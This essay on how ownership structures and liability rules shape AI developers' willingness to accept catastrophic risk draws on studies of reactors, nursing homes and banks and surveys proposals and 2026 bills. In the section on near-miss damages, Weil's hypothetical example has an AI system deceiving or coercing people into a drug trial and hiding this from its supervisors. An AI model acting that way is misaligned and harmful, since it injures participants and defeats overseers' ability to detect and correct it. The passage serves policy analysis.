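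In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared nuclear reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. The safety measures included unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety improved and output rose after the sales. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2011) estimated the gain in operating efficiency at 10%, mostly from fewer and shorter shutdowns.

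Hausman's explanation is that a reactor costs little to run once built, so every idle day is expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stops for a day loses $1.2 million in sales at $50 per megawatt-hour. Malfunctions cause shutdowns, so an owner who keeps the profits has a good reason to prevent them.

The reactor sales are a better test of ownership than the thrift conversions because they followed state reforms that presumably had little to do with how safe any one reactor was. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai 2019) corrected several problems with the original data and methods and found a much smaller effect. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 made the effect on malfunctions statistically insignificant. Still, profit-seeking owners did not make reactors measurably less safe.

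Nobody measured the risk of a meltdown, and Hausman presumed that it moves with minor incidents. Hausman expects the benefit to depend on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and to weaken at a plant that is about to shut for good. Results from abroad also suggest that ownership alone isn't enough. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) extended the research on reliability to 38 countries and found large gains from market reforms only in the United States and Canada. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors with longer licensing reviews later reported fewer safety incidents, even after many adjustments for other differences.

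Nursing homes did more harm when their owners had a stronger interest in profit. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that ample research has found lower quality at for-profit homes than at nonprofit ones. Private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and aim to resell them for more than they paid, have an even stronger interest in profit than other for-profit owners.

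*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined 4.2 million short-stay patients at for-profit American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 homes in that period. The study therefore compares private equity owners with other for-profit owners.

A before-and-after comparison showed deaths during the stay or the following 90 days rising by about 2%. But the new owners had begun to admit healthier patients, which hid part of the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using distance. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, and their distance from a private equity home has no visible connection with how ill they are. Among patients who went to a private equity home because it was nearer, mortality was 11% higher. Gupta and colleagues reported the same figure in the version that a finance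 journal published in 2024.

Hours worked by nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, fell by 3%, while the homes employed more registered nurses. The extra deaths came mainly among the lower-risk patients, who depend more on the assistants. The distance method accounts for which patients a home attracts but doesn't fully account for which homes the firms chose to buy, though the homes showed no sign of decline before the purchases.

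Other results are mixed. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five Ohio chains that found little evidence of worse quality, and another that found private equity increased nursing hours where homes competed for patients and reduced them where they didn't. Newer hospital research supports the bleaker finding. Harvard Medical School reports that emergency department deaths rose after private equity firms bought 49 hospitals, probably because of staff cuts.

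The reactors and the nursing homes both passed to owners with a stronger claim on profit, but only the nursing homes became more dangerous. The most likely reason is that an unsafe event loses more money for the owner of a reactor than for the owner of a nursing home. A reactor that malfunctions stops earning money, and a regulator can keep it shut. The average nursing home gets 75% of its revenue from the government, and families respond weakly, if at all, to published quality ratings, so an owner who cuts staff loses few customers.

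An AI developer is like the reactor owner when a model's failure drives customers away, and like the nursing-home owner when the harm falls on strangers. By stopping sales, a regulator could make the developer lose revenue in the second case too. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would lose about $5.6 billion in a month without sales, more than the $4.0 billion that the company in the earlier model spends on care. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but only in Europe.

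### Boards and risk officers at banks

In *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz compared the share returns of large banks in many countries during the financial crisis, from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose boards scored well on the usual measures of shareholder-friendly governance had significantly lower returns than others, and they had not been less risky before the crisis. In a talk on the findings, Stulz (2012) added that these banks were closer to default in 2006, and that no theory predicts that better-governed banks take less risk.

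The comparison can't show that the boards caused the losses, because banks with such boards may have differed in other ways. It still fits the third premise, since a board that answers closely to shareholders will accept risks that are profitable on average, even if depositors or taxpayers bear part of the loss when those risks go badly.

Personal wealth didn't make bankers careful either. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that American banks whose chief executives' interests were closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis than other banks, and possibly did worse. The executives mostly kept their shares and lost fortunes. They evidently didn't believe the danger was real, which weakens the hope that AI founders with $20 billion in one company will be cautious for their own sake.

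Some banks also gave power to people whose job was to limit risk. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored about 70 large American banking groups on how strong their risk management was. A group scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and among its best-paid people, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often. Groups with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

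A bank may hire a powerful risk officer because it is already cautious. Measuring the score a year before the risk reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A later study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, found that risk officers can have the opposite effect. It tracked 157 large American banks, and those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives. The paper attributes this partly to officers seeing their job as raising returns for shareholders, and partly to traders feeling free to take more risk once someone else was responsible for policing it. The two studies are compatible if a risk officer's effect depends on the officer's power and purpose rather than the title alone. An AI developer with a large safety team might likewise release riskier models because its executives trust the team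 to catch any problem.

### Which of these features OpenAI and Anthropic have

The differences between these businesses could come from who has a claim on the profit, whether someone inside has the power to stop a risk, whether an outsider inspects the business, and what sort of people chose that form of ownership.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on profit | The foundation owns 26%; investors and employees own most of the rest | Trustees own nothing; founders own about 9% and run the company |
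| Power to stop a risk | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release | A two-member board committee on safety and risk; no explicit rule that sends a disputed release to the board |
| Outside inspection | Reporting laws; state attorneys general supervise the foundation | Reporting laws; outside evaluators whom the company admits voluntarily |
| Who chose the form | Founders of a nonprofit, then executives who needed capital | The founders who still control it |

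Of the features of ownership that might change risk-taking, the claim on profit has the most evidence, from thrifts and nursing homes. Mutuals seem to be cautious because the managers who approve their loans hold no shares. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has copied this feature. Anthropic's trustees have no shares, but the executives who approve releases have billions of dollars' worth, and OpenAI's employees also hold shares.

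OpenAI has the stronger internal check, at least formally, because the power to halt a release gives much more control than the pay and seniority that Ellul and Yerramilli measured.

Outside inspection is weak at both. Anthropic's evaluators may learn as much as a nuclear inspector does, but they can't shut anything down, and the company could stop admitting them. The reactor evidence suggests that the lack of shutdown power is a serious gap, because a credible threat of closure can give a company a financial reason to be careful.

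Selection is the hardest explanation to rule out, because there are few AI developers and their founders designed the ownership structures. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 could have resulted from its trust and special shares, or from the views of seven founders who would have paused under any charter. If the founders are the cause, a rival that copied Anthropic's structure would not become more careful, and Anthropic might become less careful once they leave.

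## Proposals to make owners bear the uncovered loss

Putting a trust or foundation in charge of a company doesn't change how much its owners can lose, but several lawyers and economists have proposed laws that would. Some would make the owners or other parties pay for harm beyond the company's worth, which would undermine the second premise. Others would charge for the risk before a catastrophe happens, which would undermine the fourth.

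| Who would pay | When | How victims or the state would collect |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | After a disaster | A bill to each, in proportion to their shares |
| Whoever controls the company | After a disaster | One lawsuit |
| Rival developers | After a disaster that the company can't pay for | A levy based on each rival's riskiness |
| The developer | After a near miss | Extra damages in court |
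| The developer | Before it trains a model | A compulsory fee |
| Executives | After a disaster | Forfeited pay or personal damages |

In the opening example, a release with a 1% chance of catastrophe gains the owners of a $1.5 trillion company $84 billion on average, because they would not bear $14.5 trillion of the harm. A perfect remedy would make them bear it, so they would lose $61 billion on average, the same as society.

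### Shareholders

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposed ending limited liability for injuries to outsiders while keeping it for ordinary debts such as bank loans. Shareholders would pay whatever damages the company couldn't, in proportion to their shares. Business partners face a harsher rule, under which any one of them can owe the whole debt. Applied to shareholders, that rule would force the wealthy ones to monitor everyone else's assets. If a hotel fire does $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay, an investor with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million under the proportional rule but up to $200 million under the partners' rule.

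Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that even a catastrophic judgment would exceed a company's value by more than about five times. At that limit, an investor with $5,000 of shares in a $100,000 portfolio would owe $25,000. In the opening example, the uncovered harm is almost ten times the company's value, and the same investor would owe $48,000.

A founder with $20 billion in the company and $1 billion elsewhere would owe $193 billion but could pay only the $1 billion. The rule would affect founders mainly through the share price. If investors knew about the 1% risk, they would pay $145 billion less for the company because of the expected liability. News of the release would then cut the company's value by $61 billion and the founder's fortune by about $800 million, before any harm had occurred. But investors seldom see a safety team's estimates.

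Rich corporate shareholders would react more directly. In an earlier example, a cloud company that owned a tenth of a developer and sold it computing power would accept up to a 20% risk of disaster. If it also owed a tenth of the $9 trillion in uncovered harm, it would accept at most 3.6%.

The law would also have to set the date that determines which shareholders are liable, or shareholders would sell at the first sign of trouble. Hansmann and Kraakman choose the date when victims file claims, when managers learn that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor, whichever comes first. Suppose a company releases a model in March and its managers learn in June that it helped someone start an epidemic. A fund that sold in April would owe nothing, while one that bought shares in May and still held them in June would have to pay.

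Joseph Grundfest, a law professor, objected that risky shares would end up with people whom courts could not force to pay. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, identify four ways of avoiding liability in Grundfest's argument. Companies could raise money through convertible bonds and other substitutes for shares. Banks could create funds that held only one risky company's stock. Many small shareholders would owe too little to be worth pursuing, and foreign investors could live where courts ignore American judgments. Another critic, Janet Cooper Alexander, argued that individual states lacked the jurisdiction to run such a system, though she showed how Congress could create one.

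Hansmann and Kraakman reply that courts could treat the disguised investments as shares, and that a federal law could bring all the claims into one court and make shareholders pay the cost of collecting from them. These answers are fairly convincing, because a company would have to replace nearly all its ordinary shares before the remaining shareholders were too poor to pay, and a court would notice the change.

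They concede that foreign investors are the hardest problem. In hazardous industries, they would require about 60% of shareholders to be Americans, institutions with substantial assets in the United States, or residents of countries that enforce American judgments. They chose that figure arbitrarily. A company could avoid the quota by buying a very large amount of insurance, but no insurer would sell an AI developer nearly enough. Congress would therefore have to restrict who may own some of the country's most valuable companies.

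### Those who control the company

LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, proposes a federal law that would let victims pursue whoever controls a company, even someone who owns no shares. They could usually collect through one lawsuit instead of thousands. Controllers anywhere in the world would have to accept the authority of American courts, and those who didn't pay a judgment could no longer do business in the United States. LoPucki offers this as the answer to Grundfest's point about foreign investors.

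Whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act would be liable. A founder who released a dangerous model and then sold their stake would still owe damages, whereas under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule the founder could avoid liability by selling before the danger became known.

The law would have the most effect where the controller is a rich company. A technology group could no longer protect its other businesses by putting its AI developer in a thinly funded subsidiary. But the law would add little at Anthropic or OpenAI. The shares of Anthropic's seven founders were worth about $140 billion at the listing price, and a catastrophe would destroy most of that value anyway. Similarly, the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI.

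LoPucki would hold people liable only if they exercised control, not if they merely had the power to. Under that rule, a court might not hold Anthropic's trustees liable if they only elected directors, but might do so if they intervened in a release and it still caused harm. That would give trustees a reason to avoid intervening in the decisions they are supposed to influence.

### Rival developers

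Under Friedman's proposal, *shared residual liability*, other frontier developers would cover the damages that the responsible company couldn't pay. American states have a similar arrangement for insurance, in which competitors help pay a failed insurer's claims.

Suppose three developers are worth $1.5 trillion each and one of them causes $5 trillion of harm. That developer loses its full $1.5 trillion, and the other two owe up to $3 trillion of the remaining $3.5 trillion. In practice, victims would collect much less than $3 trillion from the other two, because those companies would have to raise cash by selling shares while the whole industry was in crisis.

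The company that caused the disaster loses the same $1.5 trillion as it would without the scheme, so any extra care has to come from pressure from its rivals. In the earlier model, a developer acting alone spends $4.0 billion on care and leaves a 0.13% risk. If all three companies could agree to do what was best for them jointly, the developer would spend $6.2 billion, which is almost the socially optimal amount, and leave a 0.04% risk.

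Friedman expects the companies to negotiate safety standards, commission outside audits and share tools for keeping models under control. With shared liability, a developer that invented such a tool would want its rivals to copy it.

Cooperation on safety could become collusion. Friedman thinks competition law would probably allow genuine cooperation on safety, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. The hardest case is delay, which is an expensive precaution but also what a cartel would want. In the example, the extra care prevents $4.4 billion of expected harm per release. If cooperation also let a developer with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue charge 10% more, its customers would pay an extra $1.7 billion every quarter. An exemption for shared testing and tools would therefore be much safer than one that let developers agree on release dates without a regulator's approval.

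Friedman would also charge riskier companies more, using a formula that might include computing power, the size of a company's models and its revenue from AI. These factors mostly measure a developer's size. Two companies of the same size would owe the same even if only one had good safeguards, so the formula would do little to reward care.

The responsible company would generally have to spend everything it had before its rivals paid. Friedman would consider an exception for a company whose survival might protect the public, perhaps because it was close to a safety breakthrough, but every developer in trouble would presumably claim to be close to one.

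### Extra damages for near misses

Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that courts charge developers for catastrophic risks that haven't led to a catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which the court divides among the participants by adding $20 million to each one's compensation.

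The developer pays for the whole risk only if a near miss like this is certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance, the developer would expect to pay just $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference. In general, the award should be

uncovered harm × chance of catastrophe ÷ chance of a near miss

If the release in the opening example has a 20% chance of causing a near miss, the award should be $725 billion. The owners would expect to pay a fifth of that, $145 billion, so the release would be worth minus $61 billion to them and they would refuse it. But if a near miss has only a 5% chance, the award should be $2.9 trillion, which is more than the company could pay, so it is judgment-proof again. The method can work in full only if near misses are at least 9.7 times as likely as catastrophes, because the uncovered harm is 9.7 times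 the company's value.

Weil concedes that the proposal would fail if such warnings were rare, or if the precautions that prevent small accidents did little to prevent large ones. American courts normally reserve such *punitive damages* for malice or recklessness. They also dislike awards many times larger than the harm, and the award in the drug trial is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

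Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate the risk consistently, and suspects that developers would consider spending on good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil answers that every policy on catastrophic risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury at least has seen how one system failed. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers regulation, but a jury may still learn very little from one failure about whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% or 0.02%, and the size of the award depends on that probability.

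Large awards would also give developers a reason to hide near misses. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan warns that any liability for damages can discourage a company from investigating its own risks, since its findings may help the people who sue it. As one remedy, Ramakrishnan suggests increasing the damages when a developer made no reasonable effort to discover and disclose an incident.

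### A compulsory fee

Under Trout's alternative, developers of models above a certain size would have to pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would cover catastrophic losses. The scheme doesn't depend on near misses, and because developers would pay in advance, they couldn't avoid paying by going bankrupt.

To set the fees, the government would survey experts, including the developers, about the probability of particular disasters. It would reward their answers using the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40% of the experts put a risk above 0.1%, but on average they had expected only 25% to do so, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, an expert does best by answering honestly if enough of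 the others do.

Developers would still want to understate the risk to keep their fees down. Trout would therefore have independent experts far outnumber them, and might ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Trout also proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

If the experts correctly estimate the risk at 1%, a fee equal to the expected uncovered harm would be $145 billion, and the company would abandon the project. If they estimate it at 0.1%, the fee would be $14.5 billion, and the company would go ahead. The survey rewards experts for reporting what they believe, but their estimates can still be wrong, and nobody can check them against past catastrophes.

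Another problem is that the fee affects the decision to train a model but not the later decision to release it, because a developer can't recover the fee by withholding the model. Trout also recommends basing the fee on computing power, so safeguards would lower it only after they had changed the experts' answers in the next survey. A second fee at release, based on tests of the finished model, would address both problems, but the government would have to assess each model.

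Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, adding more public money to projects that several developers support. The formula sets a project's total funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If three developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $9 million in total, but if one developer gave the whole $3 million, the government would add nothing. Developers could abuse this by funding each other's projects, so the scheme needs its own rules against collusion.

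Weil doubted that a tax on AI risk would work, because it is hard to measure how much each of a developer's actions adds to the risk. Trout's survey is meant to solve that problem. The choice between their proposals depends on whether experts can estimate a risk in advance better than a jury can after seeing a smaller failure.

### Executives' pay and personal liability

The people who approve a release would also be more cautious if they stood to lose more than their shares in a disaster. A company could defer part of their pay for, say, ten years and cancel it if the company failed or one of its models caused a catastrophe. Because the deferred sum is fixed, it works like a loan to the company and gives the executive a lender's reason to be cautious. Executives could also lose this pay over harms that appear after they leave.

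In the opening example, an executive with $20 million in shares gains about $1.1 million on average from the release. Putting another $20 million in deferred pay at stake lowers that gain only to about $0.9 million. An executive would accept the same risk as society only if the ratio of deferred pay to shares equaled the ratio of uncovered harm to the company's value. That ratio is 9.7 to 1, so this executive would need $193 million in deferred pay. A company could reach the ratio more cheaply by giving its executives fewer shares.

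Deferring enough pay is possible for a hired manager, but a founder with $20 billion in shares would need $193 billion in deferred pay. An executive paid only in deferred sums would be too cautious and oppose any release that carried a risk, however great its benefits. The contract would also have to define a catastrophe, and the executive would lose no pay for harm that nobody traced to the model.

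Ramakrishnan suggests making officers and directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company hadn't hired independent experts to look for that kind of danger. They might also be liable if the company had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might well have prevented the disaster. Their savings would compensate few victims, but the threat could change behaviour, because a director can avoid the first kind of liability by voting to hire the experts, which costs the director nothing. A law would have to stop insurers and the company from paying on the director's behalf. The penalty may soon matter less, because *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

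### Whether liability should come second to regulation

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think liability should support regulation and fill the gap until it arrives. They value lawsuits because courts can adapt to new technology case by case and are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency. But they argue that victims may struggle to prove which model harmed them, that cases take years, and that damages can't deter harm beyond a company's means.

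They also point out that the effect of liability depends on how dangerous a company thinks its model is, so the developer that most underestimates the danger will be the keenest to release. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, each with a true risk of 1%. A perfect liability rule makes all five release only if they estimate the risk to be below society's limit of about 0.6%. If their estimates are 0.3%, 0.7%, 1%, 1.4% and 1.6%, the average is correct, but the first developer still releases its model because its own estimate is below the limit. Making owners liable for the full harm doesn't correct that mistake. Trout's survey might, because the fee would reflect many people's estimates.

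Weil replies that courts can address very large harms if they make developers pay for near misses, and that legislatures can write the rules now instead of waiting for cases. To restrain overconfident developers, Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that a developer would also have to convince an insurer that the risk is acceptable. But an insurer that would pay at most about $20 billion has little reason to worry about a further $5 trillion in losses.

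Weil's strongest argument is that a regulator can't write rules to ensure safety when nobody yet knows how to achieve it. Rules tend to require established practices, whereas a company that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to look for better ones. This is a good objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to giving a regulator the power to block a release, which works even when the company can't pay for the harm.

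Ramakrishnan has since added another reason not to rely on liability. A developer that has caused harm large enough to bankrupt it may wait years for the judgment. Until then it has almost nothing left to lose, and an enormous success might save it, so it may rush to develop even more dangerous models. Only someone with the authority to stop the company during those years could prevent that.

### Bills before lawmakers in December 2026

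The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. On that description, developers would be liable if a model broke into a company without being told to, but perhaps not if a criminal had told it to. The draft would also place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

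Two other bills would also let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December.

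Other proposals would make it easier to win a lawsuit. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill in July that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies control the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller businesses.

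A companion bill for the states, also from the Future of Life Institute (2026), would let courts hold several companies in a model's supply chain liable for the same harm. Victims could then collect from a richer company if the developer ran out of money. Apart from this provision, the bills mainly affect whether a developer is liable, not how much it can pay.

Europe's proposed AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents with AI agents. Jahangir also interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal.

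Some American bills would protect developers instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would make doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for checking the AI tools they use. PYMNTS reports that Lummis denies the bill gives AI blanket immunity, on the grounds that developers would have to publish their models' specifications. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes the bill as offering developers limited liability in return for transparency. The bill concerns professional advice, so it would matter more for a wrong diagnosis than for an attack on a power grid.

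Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, released in March 2026, would override state AI regulations, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). If Congress overrode state safety laws without replacing them, AI developers' directors would face fewer legal limits on the risks they could approve.

van der Merwe and colleagues advise against any broad shield like the one that protects websites from liability for what their users post. They are also wary of protecting only developers that follow set standards, because such a company would have less reason to do more than the standards require.
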